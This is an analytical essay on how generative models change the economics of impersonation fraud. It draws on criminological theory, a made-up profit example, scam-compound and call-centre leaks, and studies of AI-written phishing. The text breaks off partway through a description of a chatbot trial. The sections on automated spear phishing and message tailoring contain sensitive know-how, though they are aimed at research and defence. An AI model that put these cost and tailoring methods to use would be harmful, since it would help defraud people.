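# How generative models change the economics of impersonation fraud

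## Impersonation fraud and the three conditions for a crime

Impersonation fraud is the crime of obtaining money or data by posing as a real person or organization that the victim trusts. Examples include a caller who claims to work for the victim's bank and a stranger who writes to a fan under the name of a country singer. The crime is much older than computers, and for most of its history it took a lot of work, since someone had to write the letters, keep up the conversation and sound right on the telephone. Generative models, AI systems that produce text, speech or pictures on request, can now do much of this work for very little money.

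The effect of generative models on impersonation fraud depends on more than the cost of impersonating someone. A fraud also needs a person willing to commit it, a victim within reach who has something to lose, and no one who steps in to stop it. Public figures, such as celebrities, officials and executives, are especially relevant because many people know of them without knowing them personally. An offender can use a public figure's name to approach anyone in that figure's audience, the people who know and trust the figure.

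Several related acts are easy to confuse with impersonation fraud. In an account takeover, the offender gets into a real account, for instance with a stolen password, and acts from inside it. Impersonation fraud doesn't require a break-in, because a new account with a copied name and photograph is enough, but the two combine when someone takes over a singer's real account and asks the followers for money. Identity theft usually means using another person's details to get something from an institution, such as a loan. It exploits that person's credit record, whereas impersonation fraud exploits their reputation with other people. Parody copies a person openly and works only if the audience notices. A political deepfake, such as a fabricated recording of a candidate before an election, may deceive as well as any fraud, but its maker wants votes or confusion rather than the viewer's money. The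 purpose decides the classification, so a fabricated video of a president recommending a cryptocurrency is impersonation fraud if it was made to collect deposits.

### Three frauds in a public figure's name

A false endorsement is an advertisement in which a television presenter or a famous investor seems to recommend a trading scheme or a remedy. Viewers who click on it reach the offender's sales pitch. The offender pays to reach many strangers but deals individually only with those who respond.

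In a false private relationship, by contrast, one person deceives one other person, often over months. A fan receives a message that seems to come from the star. A friendship or romance develops, and the offender then asks for something, perhaps a fee to arrange a meeting or help with a bank account that a divorce has supposedly frozen. Most of the offender's work is keeping up the conversation.

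In the false official contact, a fraudster poses as a minister, general or chief executive and calls or writes to someone in the official's circle, such as a colleague, donor or foreign counterpart. The request is typically urgent and confidential, and may be for a transfer, a document or a login code. There are few possible targets, and some know the official's manner well, but a single success can be worth a great deal.

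In all three, the person deceived loses money or data, and the person impersonated loses some control over their name. The public figure often finds out late, perhaps from an angry stranger who believes the figure owes them money. Because the figure made no payment, they have nothing to dispute with a bank. The harm to them also outlasts the fraud, since an audience that has learned to distrust messages in a celebrity's name will also distrust genuine ones, such as a charity appeal.

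### What the generative tools do

A language model is an AI system that writes and converses in text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it, and then train it further to follow instructions. It writes a reply by repeating that prediction, adding each result to the text so far. Because each prediction takes the preceding conversation into account, the model can keep to a subject and a tone, and it can do so in many languages. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. The system that produces it has learned from recordings of many speakers how voices differ, so it can capture the characteristics of one voice from a sample and apply them to new sentences. A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not,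 so a voice clone used this way is also a deepfake. Video software may lay one person's face over another's, following the expressions frame by frame, or alter existing footage so that the lips match new speech. Some systems work fast enough for a live call.

*Artificial intelligence in social engineering* (Dzuba, 2025) reviews research on the use of AI tools to manipulate people into giving up money or access. Studies repeatedly report that the bad grammar and generic phrasing that used to help people recognise fraudulent messages have largely disappeared. Dzuba also argues that automation makes more people worth targeting and weakens the defences around them. The review's own case material came mostly from security companies' reports and news articles, which favour striking incidents, so it is better at showing how the tools could matter than how often they do.

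### Why crime rose with prosperity

Dzuba organised the review around routine activity theory, one of the most cited theories in criminology. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published it in 1979 to explain a puzzle in American crime rates after the Second World War. Crime rose through much of the prosperous 1960s, and the rise slowed in the 1970s, during recession and growing unemployment. Many sociological theories traced crime to poverty and disadvantage, which would imply the opposite pattern.

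Cohen and Felson looked for the answer in people's daily routines. Prosperity put more cars on the road, which offenders could use to travel further and could also steal. More married women took jobs and more young people went to college, which left homes empty for much of the day. Offenders came across more unguarded things to steal, so theft could rise without anyone becoming more dishonest.

The resulting theory has three conditions. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Crime analysis for problem solvers in 60 small steps* (2016), a manual for police analysts, a predatory crime occurs when a likely offender and a suitable target come together in time and place without a capable guardian present. The likely offender, usually called the motivated offender in criminology, is a person or group willing to commit the crime if it is worthwhile. A suitable target is a person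 or object that is valuable, visible, reachable and easy enough to exploit, such as a television in an empty house. A capable guardian is anyone or anything whose presence prevents the crime, such as a neighbour or a lock. Because a crime needs all three conditions at once, it can become more common even if the number of offenders stays the same, and adding a guardian can prevent it without reforming the offender.

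Impersonation fraud fits this scheme, except that the offender needs the guardian to take part. According to the manual, most guardians are ordinary people looking after themselves, their families and their own belongings. A burglar waits for such a person to go out, but an impersonator has to reach them, because the owner of the money is the one who has to send it. Protection then depends on whether the owner recognises the deception or someone else intervenes before the money is gone.

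The person being impersonated does not fit clearly into any of the three conditions. An offender who impersonates a public figure is not after that figure's money, so the figure is not the target, but the offender uses the figure's reputation to reach the target. The figure can also act as a guardian by warning the audience, but only after learning of the fraud.

### Guardians, handlers and place managers

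Criminologists later noticed that protecting the target is only one way to prevent a crime. Eck (2003), in *Police Problems*, described an expanded version of the theory with a "controller" for each element. The guardian protects the target. The handler, whom Felson added in 1986, knows the offender well enough to restrain them, as a parent, friend or probation officer might. The place manager, whom Eck added in the 1990s, controls the place where offender and target meet, and is typically someone like a landlord, bar owner or bus driver.

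In impersonation fraud, the place manager is usually an online platform, which admits the offender, sets the rules and can close the account. Banks and sceptical relatives are guardians. Handlers seem scarce, because an offender who works from another country under a false name may have nobody nearby who both knows about the work and objects to it. The distinction between roles matters because they protect different numbers of people. A bank that delays a payment protects one customer, while a platform that removes a false profile protects everyone the profile would have reached.

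Eck put the controllers at the centre of the explanation because offenders and targets often meet without a crime taking place. A successful crime encourages the offender to try again, but it usually also alerts the victim and the controllers, who make the next attempt harder, and the problem dies down. Where crimes keep recurring, Eck argued, the controllers do not learn about them, choose not to act, or cannot act effectively. Each of these failures could occur in an impersonation fraud. A singer may never hear of the profile that bears her name. A platform that earns money from an advertisement may put off examining it. A daughter may know about the fraud but fail to persuade her father that the actress he writes to is an impostor.

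The manual adds a rough way to diagnose which control has failed. In a "wolf" problem, the same offenders attack different targets in different places, which the manual attributes to weak handlers. In a "duck" problem, different offenders keep attacking the same victim. In a "den" problem, different offenders and different victims keep meeting in one badly managed place. Pure cases are rare. A single group that writes to thousands of fans across several platforms is mostly a wolf problem. An advertising system through which unrelated groups keep finding unrelated victims looks more like a den problem, and arresting one of those groups would leave the system unchanged.

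### Whether offenders and targets still meet

All of this assumes that offender and target come together somewhere. Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, asked whether a theory with that requirement could apply to the internet. A street robber and a victim must be on the same street at the same time, which lets criminologists explain why robberies cluster where they do. Yar objected that online places are volatile and have no distance between them, and that online activity lacks a city's shared timetable. Yar also discussed the idea that the internet is a "force multiplier", letting one person with few resources affect thousands of others at once. Yar concluded that the theory's core concepts carry over to a significant degree, but that the differences are too great to apply the whole framework unchanged.

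Eck had already encountered a version of this difficulty when he and the criminologist Ronald Clarke set apart "system" problems, such as computer viruses and mail bombs. In these, the offender never has to come into contact with the target because a network takes the place of a shared location. A later table from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds cyberspace as a twelfth environment to Eck and Clarke's eleven.

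Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, give a fuller reply. They argue that the theory requires only some way for people to converge with other people or with things, not a shared physical location, and that a network provides one even when the parties are there at different times. The victim of a fraudulent email, for example, still has to open it. Convergence may even be easier online, because an offender can post something once and leave it for victims to come across later. They call the sites of these encounters "cyber places" and distinguish them by how users interact there, how much others can see, and what people mostly come to do. The three frauds in a public figure's name differ in these respects. An advertisement appears in a feed that people browse for amusement, where the platform and other users can see it. A false romance moves into private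 messages, where no one who might object can see it. A false call from a minister happens live and may end before the recipient has consulted anyone.

The reply succeeds, but the theory loses some of its predictive power online. Much of that power in cities came from distance and daily schedules, and Miró-Llinares and Moneva accept that many of the practical methods built on geography will not transfer. The theory still predicts that crime will concentrate in particular places with particular managers, and this prediction matters most for fraud on platforms. Research they cite also found a pattern similar to the original puzzle: wealthier countries with a larger share of internet users report more spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing personal data).

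Tests on individual victims have given less clear results. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, wrote that neither theoretical analysis nor earlier empirical work had settled whether the theory suits online crime. They examined the effects of value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship in a sample of 9,161, and Dzuba interprets their findings as leaving the question open. For impersonation fraud, it is therefore safer to use the theory as a list of things to examine than to derive predictions from it.

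### Where new offenders come from

Another objection is that the approach neglects the offender, which Miró-Llinares and Moneva count among its weaknesses. Cohen and Felson took criminal inclination as given, and the police manual defends this assumption by saying that ordinary greed and selfishness explain most of that inclination.

The assumption did little harm when the question was why burglars found more empty houses, but it makes the effect of cheap tools hard to judge. Suppose that false celebrity endorsements double after voice clones become widely available. Established groups may be running twice as many advertisements, or people who had never tried fraud may have taken it up because they no longer need good English or a gift for mimicry. Routine activity theory is compatible with both explanations and cannot by itself be used to tell which is right. The difference matters to the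 police, because arresting a few established groups would do little to stop many newcomers.

Defenders of the theory can partly answer this by arguing that opportunity can increase the total amount of crime, as well as steer existing offenders towards one crime or another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing makes this argument, though it acknowledges that most criminologists disagree, and its best evidence concerns suicide rather than crime. As Britain replaced a lethal household gas with a harmless one, suicides by gas in England and Wales fell from 2,637 in 1958 to 14 in 1976, and suicides of all kinds fell from 5,298 to 3,816. Suicides by other methods rose, but by less than half as much as suicides by gas fell. If removing an easy means can prevent an act that seems deeply motivated, then supplying one might plausibly produce acts that would not otherwise have occurred. The analogy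 is limited, because suicide is very different from fraud and the British figures show what happened when a means was removed, whereas generative models add one.

Dzuba raises the possibility that an AI system which finds victims and talks to them with little human input might itself count as the motivated offender. In economic terms, the offender is fairly clearly still the person or group that starts the system and collects the money, however much of the work the software does, and automation lowers their costs.

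Criminologists usually fill the gap with rational choice theory, which holds that offenders seek to benefit themselves, though with poor information, little planning and many mistakes. On this view, willingness to offend is not a fixed trait of certain people. Someone who was not tempted by fraud when it took months of writing letters may try it when software does the writing, if the expected income still exceeds the expense and the risk.

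## What motivated offenders spend and earn

An offender's profit from impersonation fraud depends on only a few terms:

Profit = (people approached × yield) − advertising − conversation labour − production − cash-out − expected punishment

Yield is the average income per person approached, or the share who pay times the average payment. If 2% pay $4,000 each, the yield is $80. Advertising covers whatever the offender spends to reach people, including fees to middlemen. Conversation labour is the work of writing to or calling those who respond, and production is the work of making the false material, such as a website or a video. Cash-out, turning a victim's payment into money the offender can safely use, normally costs a percentage of the payment. Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught times the severity of the penalty, such as prison or the loss of property.

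Conversation labour is largely a marginal cost, because it rises with each additional person an offender approaches or talks to. Production is mostly a one-off cost, since the same video can be shown to ten viewers or a million. When marginal costs fall, offenders can profitably talk to people who were not worth the expense before. A fall in one-off costs mainly increases the number of offenders who can afford to start.

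### An illustrative campaign

The following campaign is invented, and its round figures only illustrate the formula. An offender spends $10,000 on advertisements with a false endorsement from a famous investor. The advertisements bring in 500 leads, people who respond and leave their contact details. Talking to each lead costs $12, and the website and video cost $2,000. Ten leads become victims and pay $4,000 each, and cash-out takes 30%. In a second version, language models and image tools cut the cost of conversation to $0.50 a lead and the cost of the website and video to $50. In a third version, the price of advertising also doubles.

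| | Human labour | Cheap models | Cheap models, dearer advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from ten victims | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Advertising | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Conversation with 500 leads | $6,000 | $250 | $250 |
| Production | $2,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Cash-out | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Profit before expected punishment | $10,000 | $17,700 | $7,700 |

The models save the offender $7,700. That is less than a fifth of the campaign's income, but it raises profit by 77% because the offender keeps all of it. The gain is fairly fragile. If the price of advertising doubled, as a platform might arrange for advertisers it suspects, the offender would be worse off than before the models arrived. The same would happen if the software were modestly less skilled in conversation than a human. Each victim is worth $2,800 after cash-out, so losing three of the ten victims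 a human would have kept would wipe out the saving.

### Why a fraudster might prefer an implausible story

An offender who pays $12 for every conversation can't afford to talk to everyone. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this constraint to explain why emails offering a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa so often mention Nigeria. In one online catalogue of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. By then many people associated Nigeria with this fraud, and scammers who made up corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes could presumably have named a different country too.

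In Herley's explanation, sending the emails is almost free, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply will become suspicious or back out before they pay. Suppose a person who would pay brings the offender a net gain of G, and an attempt on anyone else costs C. If the chance that a given person will pay is p, the expected return from pursuing them is pG − (1 − p)C, which is positive only when p is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred would pay, for example, pursuing everybody is profitable only when G is more than 99 times C.

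An absurd story raises the share of repliers who eventually pay, because it puts off nearly everyone who would have dropped out later. Herley accepts that a more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but argues that it would earn less because the extra repliers who never pay would cost more than the extra victims brought in.

As people who would pay become rarer, the number an offender can profitably defraud falls even faster. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the offender can tell likely payers from unlikely ones fairly well. If one person in ten would pay, the offender profits most by pursuing 82% of those who would. If only one in a hundred would pay, that share drops to 34%, because finding the rest would mean too many wasted conversations. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore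 reduces the number of actual victims almost 24-fold.

*Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a post on the cognitive science site Cognition and Culture, objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The familiar story may be what beginners copy because it is cheap, while a smaller number of better stories make more money. This is a fair objection to the explanation of the emails, but it weakens the decision rule less, because that rule follows from the costs regardless of why scammers mention Nigeria.

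Under that rule, cheaper conversations make much less promising leads worth pursuing. In the illustrative campaign, where a victim is worth $2,800 after cash-out, a lead is worth pursuing at $12 a conversation if the chance of payment is above 0.43%, or about one in 233. At $0.50, the threshold is 0.018%, or one in 5,600. Suppose that only one person in 10,000 would ever pay, which is one of Herley's guesses for the Nigerian emails. At $12, the story has to filter the replies until payers are about 43 times as common as in the general population. At $0.50, they need to be only about 1.8 times as common. The offender can then afford to tell a believable story and keep the potential victims whom the absurd one drove away.

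Herley proposed defending against fraud by flooding offenders with plausible leads who will never pay. Some volunteers already do this by hand, luring fraudsters into pointless correspondence. Generative models also weaken this defence by making conversation cheaper, since a false lead that used to waste $12 of labour would waste only 50 cents.

These thresholds, however, apply to leads the offender already has. In the illustrative campaign, each lead costs $20 in advertising before any conversation begins. With that cost included, another lead is worth buying if the chance of payment is at least 1.14% with human labour or 0.73% with cheap models, a much smaller change than for existing leads. Cheap models should therefore matter most where first contact is nearly free, as with emails and direct messages to a singer's followers. Offenders who pay for advertisements still need them to attract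 people who are likely enough to pay.

In an earlier paper, *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), Herley distinguished attackers who spend effort on each target from those who approach everyone at almost no extra cost. To make up for the effort, the first kind has to earn more per person approached or find people worth far more than average. That helps explain why laborious frauds tended to aim at the wealthy. In *ScamGPT*, a primer on generative AI and fraud, Swartz, Marwick and Larson describe how this constraint may be loosening. They cite a case of "virtual kidnapping" that took only $750, a fraud in which a relative's cloned voice seems to plead for a ransom. They argue that automation has made elaborate deception worthwhile even for small sums.

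### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting generative models to increase impersonation fraud rests on four premises:

1. The costs of production and labour limited how much impersonation fraud took place.
2. Generative models cut those costs without cutting yield.
3. Enough suitable targets remain for offenders to approach.
4. Guardians do not offset the gain.

If all four premises are true, impersonation fraud has become more profitable and there should be more of it. The premise about past costs doesn't follow from the fact that fraud took a lot of work, because a cheaper input expands a business only if that input was limiting it. A gang that is short of victims, or of bank accounts to receive their money, might keep the savings and defraud no more people than before.

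### Labour in the scam compounds

The size of the scam compounds is the most visible evidence that labour mattered. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) described a 197-acre complex. The Star's *At this office park, scamming the world was the business* (2026) described another in Myanmar, with rows of monitors in cavernous rooms and slogans such as "Keep going" on the walls. Workers in the industry typically send messages for 12 to 16 hours a day, according to Fortune (2025), and hundreds of thousands of them are in forced labour.

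Many of these workers carry out romance-baiting, in which they build an online relationship with a victim over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. They usually pose as an invented character, so this is often not strictly impersonation fraud, but the work is almost the same as posing as a star who has befriended a fan.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% used scripts to contact targets and build trust. The other 13% were managers and specialists who extracted the money at the end, laundered it and handled the technology. Workers asked early about a target's job, family and investments, and dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts.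 An offender following Herley's rule would behave this way when conversation is expensive.

Production was already cheap. One trafficked worker had heard that a copy of an investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200. A social media profile set up with someone's identity documents cost $70 to $100. Generative models could therefore reduce production costs only slightly, at least for this kind of fraud.

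In interviews, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a commercial model. If so, the gangs with the largest workforces had the least to gain from replacing them, since coercion had already cut their labour costs while doing terrible harm to the workers.

This comparison is only a rough guide. Most of the interviewees were low-level workers who probably never saw the accounts, and model prices have been falling. Besides feeding its captive workers, a gang has to pay for recruiters, guards, dormitories, a building and protection from local officials. According to DVB (2026), Reuters found financial statements at one compound showing that its managers charged the gangs several thousand dollars a month in rent, and that some gangs were behind on payments. Soldiers can also raid the building,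 and Gressel and colleagues list protection from raids among the incentives to automate, alongside lower labour costs.

### The "Scam Empire" accounts

Costs are easier to see in call centres with paid staff. In March 2025, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published "Scam Empire" with Swedish Television and other media partners. The investigation used 1.9 terabytes of leaked data from two groups of call centres that sold fake investments. The leaked spreadsheets were detailed enough to include the cost of office parties (Daily Maverick, 2025).

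The fraud often began with an advertisement carrying a false celebrity endorsement. People who clicked on it and left their telephone number got calls from agents posing as financial advisers. A junior "conversion" agent talked them into a first deposit of about $250, and a "retention" agent then pressed them to invest more, often for months. One conversion agent noted that a 63-year-old Canadian wanted to try what he believed was Elon Musk's new trading system.

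Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics group that worked on the investigation, gives the size of the two operations in its *Scam Empire FAQ*. The Georgian one, A.K. Group, had around 85 employees and took $35.3 million from over 6,000 people in a little under three years. The other, with offices in Israel and several European countries, had at least 480 employees and took more than $247 million from nearly 27,000 people in four years. These totals equal roughly $5,900 and $9,100 per victim, respectively, and about $130,000 to $150,000 per employee per year. The per-employee figures are approximate because each headcount comes from a single month.

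The Israeli and European operation paid outside marketers, known as affiliates, to find victims through advertisements. According to Qurium's *THE HUNT*, it paid an affiliate about $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit, four times the amount of that deposit, because it expected the average victim to deposit at least $14,000 in total. The recorded totals suggest a lower average, but even $9,100 is about nine times the fee. The fee also depended on how much money people in a country were likely to have. Qurium (2025) reports $1,350 for a Canadian and $1,250 for a Spaniard. Affiliates received at least $11 million in twelve months, and their share was at least 10% of the money taken. The illustrative campaign also happens to spend $1,000 on advertising per victim, though only 2% of its leads pay, compared with 7% in the leaked records.

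Getting the money out cost at least as much. *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims' Money* (Stocks, Roonemaa and colleagues, 2025) found that the call centres used underground payment services, which lent them bank accounts in the names of front companies and wrote invoices for nonexistent goods. These services charged 10 to 17%. They were fast, with one producing an invoice for a British victim within minutes, but they often went out of service. The 30% in the illustrative campaign is therefore on the high side for fees alone, though fees don't include the cost of payments that banks block.

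Qurium's *THE MILKING* reports that victims managed to withdraw only 2% of their deposits and calls the other 98% "pure profit", though it was income before expenses. If the payment services had handled all of this income, they and the affiliates would have taken between a fifth and a little over a quarter. That leaves around $100,000 per employee per year for wages, bonuses, offices, software and the owners. Wages may have been a large expense, but the business evidently did not struggle to pay them.

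A shortage of skilled staff limited these operations more than wages did. Qurium found that the call centres constantly needed recruits and gave applicants a polygraph test to check for links to the police. Staff travelled from Israel to train the European offices. A senior colleague, called the "whisperer", listened to new retention agents' calls and told them what to say. Many victims stayed in contact for six months or more, so each one took up a lot of staff time. One agent quickly dropped a 21-year-old woman, presumably because she was unlikely to have savings.

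Victims were also scarce, since buyers paid $1,000 for a single lead. Language models can ease a shortage of people who converse well, but they don't by themselves increase the number of Canadians with savings. They may even raise the price of leads, if more call centres can handle more leads and bid for the same ones.

The industry's history also indicates that the cost of human labour did not keep this kind of fraud small. The industry grew out of high-risk currency trading in Cyprus and Israel in the mid-2000s, and moved to Eastern Europe after Israel banned one of its main products in 2017. A source for OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center* said that managers of a Kyiv call centre told staff it had taken 65 million euros in 2019. The managers may have exaggerated to motivate staff, but the figure predates capable chatbots and is similar to the average of about $62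 million a year that the Israeli and European operation later took.

The premise that production and labour costs limited fraud therefore holds only in a weaker form. Labour limited how quickly an operation could grow and how many people it could target at once, but an operation could be very profitable without generative models. Production costs mattered little where a website and someone else's photograph were enough, but they may have mattered much more for a live call in a minister's voice, which few offenders could have attempted.

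### How much offenders fear punishment

Herley assumed that online offenders face a negligible risk of arrest, and later evidence mostly supports this. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. Days after "Scam Empire" appeared, Georgian prosecutors opened a case against A.K. Group and seized property from its boss and several agents. According to iFact's *the return of the scammers*, the group soon resumed work, and leaked records showed 14 of its agents active on an internet telephone service.

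A.K. Group was one company in a much larger Georgian industry. A whistleblower quoted in JAMnews' *Fraudulent call centre industry in Georgia* described hundreds of call centres, each taking between $50,000 and $500,000 a day. Those daily figures look high, since A.K. Group's records average about $34,000 a day across several offices. But an industry even close to that size could hardly have operated if its members expected to go to prison.

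Punishment does seem to affect whom offenders choose. The call centres in the leak generally avoided victims in the country where they were based, and they treated Americans and Israelis as off limits. Qurium thinks this was probably because of the risk of lawsuits. In the formula's terms, guardians in those countries raised the expected punishment for defrauding their residents, and the offenders turned to Canadians and Spaniards instead. Criminologists call this displacement, the movement of crime to another place, target or method when one is protected.

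### New offenders or more productive ones

The compounds and call centres already existed when language models arrived, so cheaper conversation could have made them more productive or brought in competitors. For years, newcomers had been able to rent most of what a fraud needs. *Deceptive Affiliate Marketing*, a study of the kind of marketing the call centres relied on, counted 397,132 offers from 842 networks between March 2020 and December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The offers covered fake investment platforms and dating profiles as well as useless products. In China, courts ruled on 282,000 cybercrime cases between 2017 and 2021. Almost 40% involved fraud and a further 23% assisting cybercrime, according to the University of Oxford's *New paper reveals industrialisation of cybercrime in China*, a summary of research by the sociologist Qiaoyu Luo. Luo compares the work to an assembly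 line, in which some people only swap SIM cards and maintain machines, which may not be illegal on its own.

People who could talk persuasively in the victim's language were harder to hire reliably. Language models provide a substitute and also reduce the risk of starting small. Herley describes an offender with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. About 60% of the time, this offender will run out of money before finding a victim, even though the business would be profitable in the long run. At 50 cents an attempt, the same budget would pay for 20,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victims would be close to zero. On this reasoning, cheaper conversation should help beginners with little money more than established gangs that can survive a bad month.

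There is less evidence for such beginners than the theory suggests. *ScamGPT* describes generative AI as both a "force multiplier" for existing frauds and a technology that lowers the barrier to entry. As evidence of easier entry, Swartz and colleagues cite criminal networks in Southeast Asia that previously lacked the skills for profitable online fraud and used AI tools to move into it. But they also quote a United Nations finding that large, consolidated groups have been replacing small, scattered gangs, whereas easier entry alone would tend to produce the opposite. Entry can become easier while groups consolidate, but the finding makes it hard to argue that independent amateurs are taking over the business.

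The evidence that generative models make gangs more productive is stronger. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. Some gangs were testing ways for one worker to hold several conversations at once. None of the insiders described a fraud run entirely without people, and the gangs left the final step, taking the victim's money, to their most skilled staff because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. The illustrative figure of $0.50 a lead is therefore too low for any lead that reaches that step.

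The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, similarly finds in *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) that the compounds have mainly used AI to make human workers more effective, and that trafficking has not declined as a result. A Kenyan man held in one compound in Myanmar used ChatGPT to pass as a Texas cattle rancher, with local expressions and credible answers to detailed questions. The gangs have also used AI to write more convincing fake job advertisements, which lure more people into the compounds. If a worker brings in more money with a chatbot than without one, each extra captive becomes more valuable, so AI could increase forced labour for a time.

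The commission does describe one kind of new business, in which Chinese people who once worked in the compounds return home and set up small operations in apartments and offices, using translation software to defraud foreigners. Police in Jiangxi Province arrested four men who had been working from an apartment and targeting Japanese men. Ordinary participants in online fraud often receive sentences of a few months to a few years and leave prison with a criminal record and few skills besides fraud. Foreign victims almost never report to the Chinese police, which keeps the expected punishment low.

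These new businesses are run largely by experienced offenders. Arrests and a lack of lawful work pushed them to set up on their own, and translation software let a handful of people do what had previously taken a staffed compound. The best evidence so far is that AI has made existing offenders more productive and allowed some of them to work in smaller groups. Evidence that it has turned many law-abiding people into fraudsters is much weaker. If model prices keep falling, the compounds will lose the advantage of cheap captive labour but still have to pay for guards and rent, and the apartment may become the better place to work.

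## How cheap text changes the offender's work

Researchers can't run experiments on criminal gangs, but they can test whether a language model does a fraudster's writing as well as a person does, and at what price. Such tests help check the premise that generative models cut costs without cutting yield. An offender has to write a first message, adapt it to the recipient, and keep up a conversation if that person replies. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. The savings also differ by task, because an offender can send the same first message to a million people but has to carry on a separate conversation with each person who replies.

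### Writing the first message

Experiments on first messages mostly use phishing emails and count how many recipients click a link. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), 30–44% of recipients clicked the link in emails generated by the language model GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that followed the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message seem credible and relevant.

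A year later, the gap between phishing emails by AI and by human experts had closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the group sent ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched, wrote and sent on its own, and 56% when a person could correct the tool's work first.

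With only about 25 people in each group, chance could hide a true difference of 25 points in either direction between the human and AI emails. The change also came partly from the human emails, since the experts' emails did much worse than the V-Triad emails had the year before. A larger study of 9,000 people at a university gives better evidence that AI emails can match human ones. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), that study found that a model's emails, sent from inside the organization, worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

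The 54% click rate is a poor estimate of how many strangers would click. The volunteers had told the researchers their field and agreed to receive targeted marketing, so they had reason to expect an email about their interests. This probably raised the click rates for both the human-written and AI-written emails, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate.

The saving on first messages is smaller than it looks. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. For an offender on Russian wages, with a middling assumption about how many clicks lead to money, they calculated that phishing by human experts loses $2 an hour and automated phishing earns about $95. But they counted half an hour of expert work for every recipient, although the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. If we spread that half-hour over 25 recipients,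 phishing by experts earns about $80 an hour.

Heiding and colleagues point out that one email would not suit a large and varied audience. Their own email worked because every recipient was a student or researcher who might want a research job. A singer's followers also share an obvious interest, so an offender posing as the singer may need only one good message. A model then saves perhaps an hour of writing, unless the offender can't write in the followers' language at all.

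### Tailoring the message to a person

Spear phishing messages, which draw on information about a particular person, can be much more effective than generic ones. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites research in which information about the target's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%.

The obstacle to tailoring fraudulent emails to each target was the time it took. Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes per person researching four people by hand and writing each of them an email. At $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage they used, that is about $3 of labour. Their automated tool did the same work for about 4 cents. It found accurate, useful information on 88% of the participants, although they had already stated their university and field, which made the search easier.

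Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested tailoring without that head start. They picked 200 public Instagram profiles at random and had five models write 17,916 emails based on them. About ten posts per person gave a model enough to work with. They put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 an email, but at the prices they quote, an email with GPT-4's average input and output lengths would cost about $0.012. Either figure is negligible next to $3.

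Seventy people then rated a sample of emails for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing that the study concerned AI. The models' emails averaged 2.75, and real spear-phishing emails from an industry database averaged 4.44. Among the people who saw the models' emails, genuine emails from the archive of the energy company Enron averaged 3.11, so these raters found real business mail slightly more suspicious than the models' fraudulent emails. Emails that impersonated a trusted person or organization were rated especially low. Romantic approaches were among the highest rated, probably because they tended to come from unfamiliar senders. Each type had only five examples, but the pattern fits the way impersonation fraud exploits the victim's existing trust.

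The comparison favours the models in two ways. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, which is likely to miss any that fooled everyone. The raters were also not the people the emails targeted. A typical email took only one or two details from the target's posts, and the model invented most of the other names and places. A rater can't tell that a supposed mutual friend doesn't exist, but the target might. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of how people judge tailored workplace emails, makes the general point that researchers should keep such ratings clearly separate from behaviour in the field.

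The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in effectiveness, and it is large enough to change whom an offender approaches. At $3 a message, tailoring makes sense only if the offender expects to earn more than $3 per person approached, but at a few cents, it may be worthwhile to tailor a message to almost anyone with a public profile. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has moved from writing messages to delivering them, for instance past spam filters.

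### Keeping up a conversation

Most of the labour in the scam compounds went into conversation. Interviews by Gressel and colleagues suggest that much of this work needed little individual skill, since standard training let gangs put inexperienced people to work quickly. Senior staff handled the final step, so a gang could replace its junior workers with a model without changing the rest of the operation.

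Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day trial on WhatsApp to see whether a model could do a junior worker's job. Each participant texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training. The other was a system of language models that imitated human texting, including its pauses and small mistakes. The participants believed that both were people.

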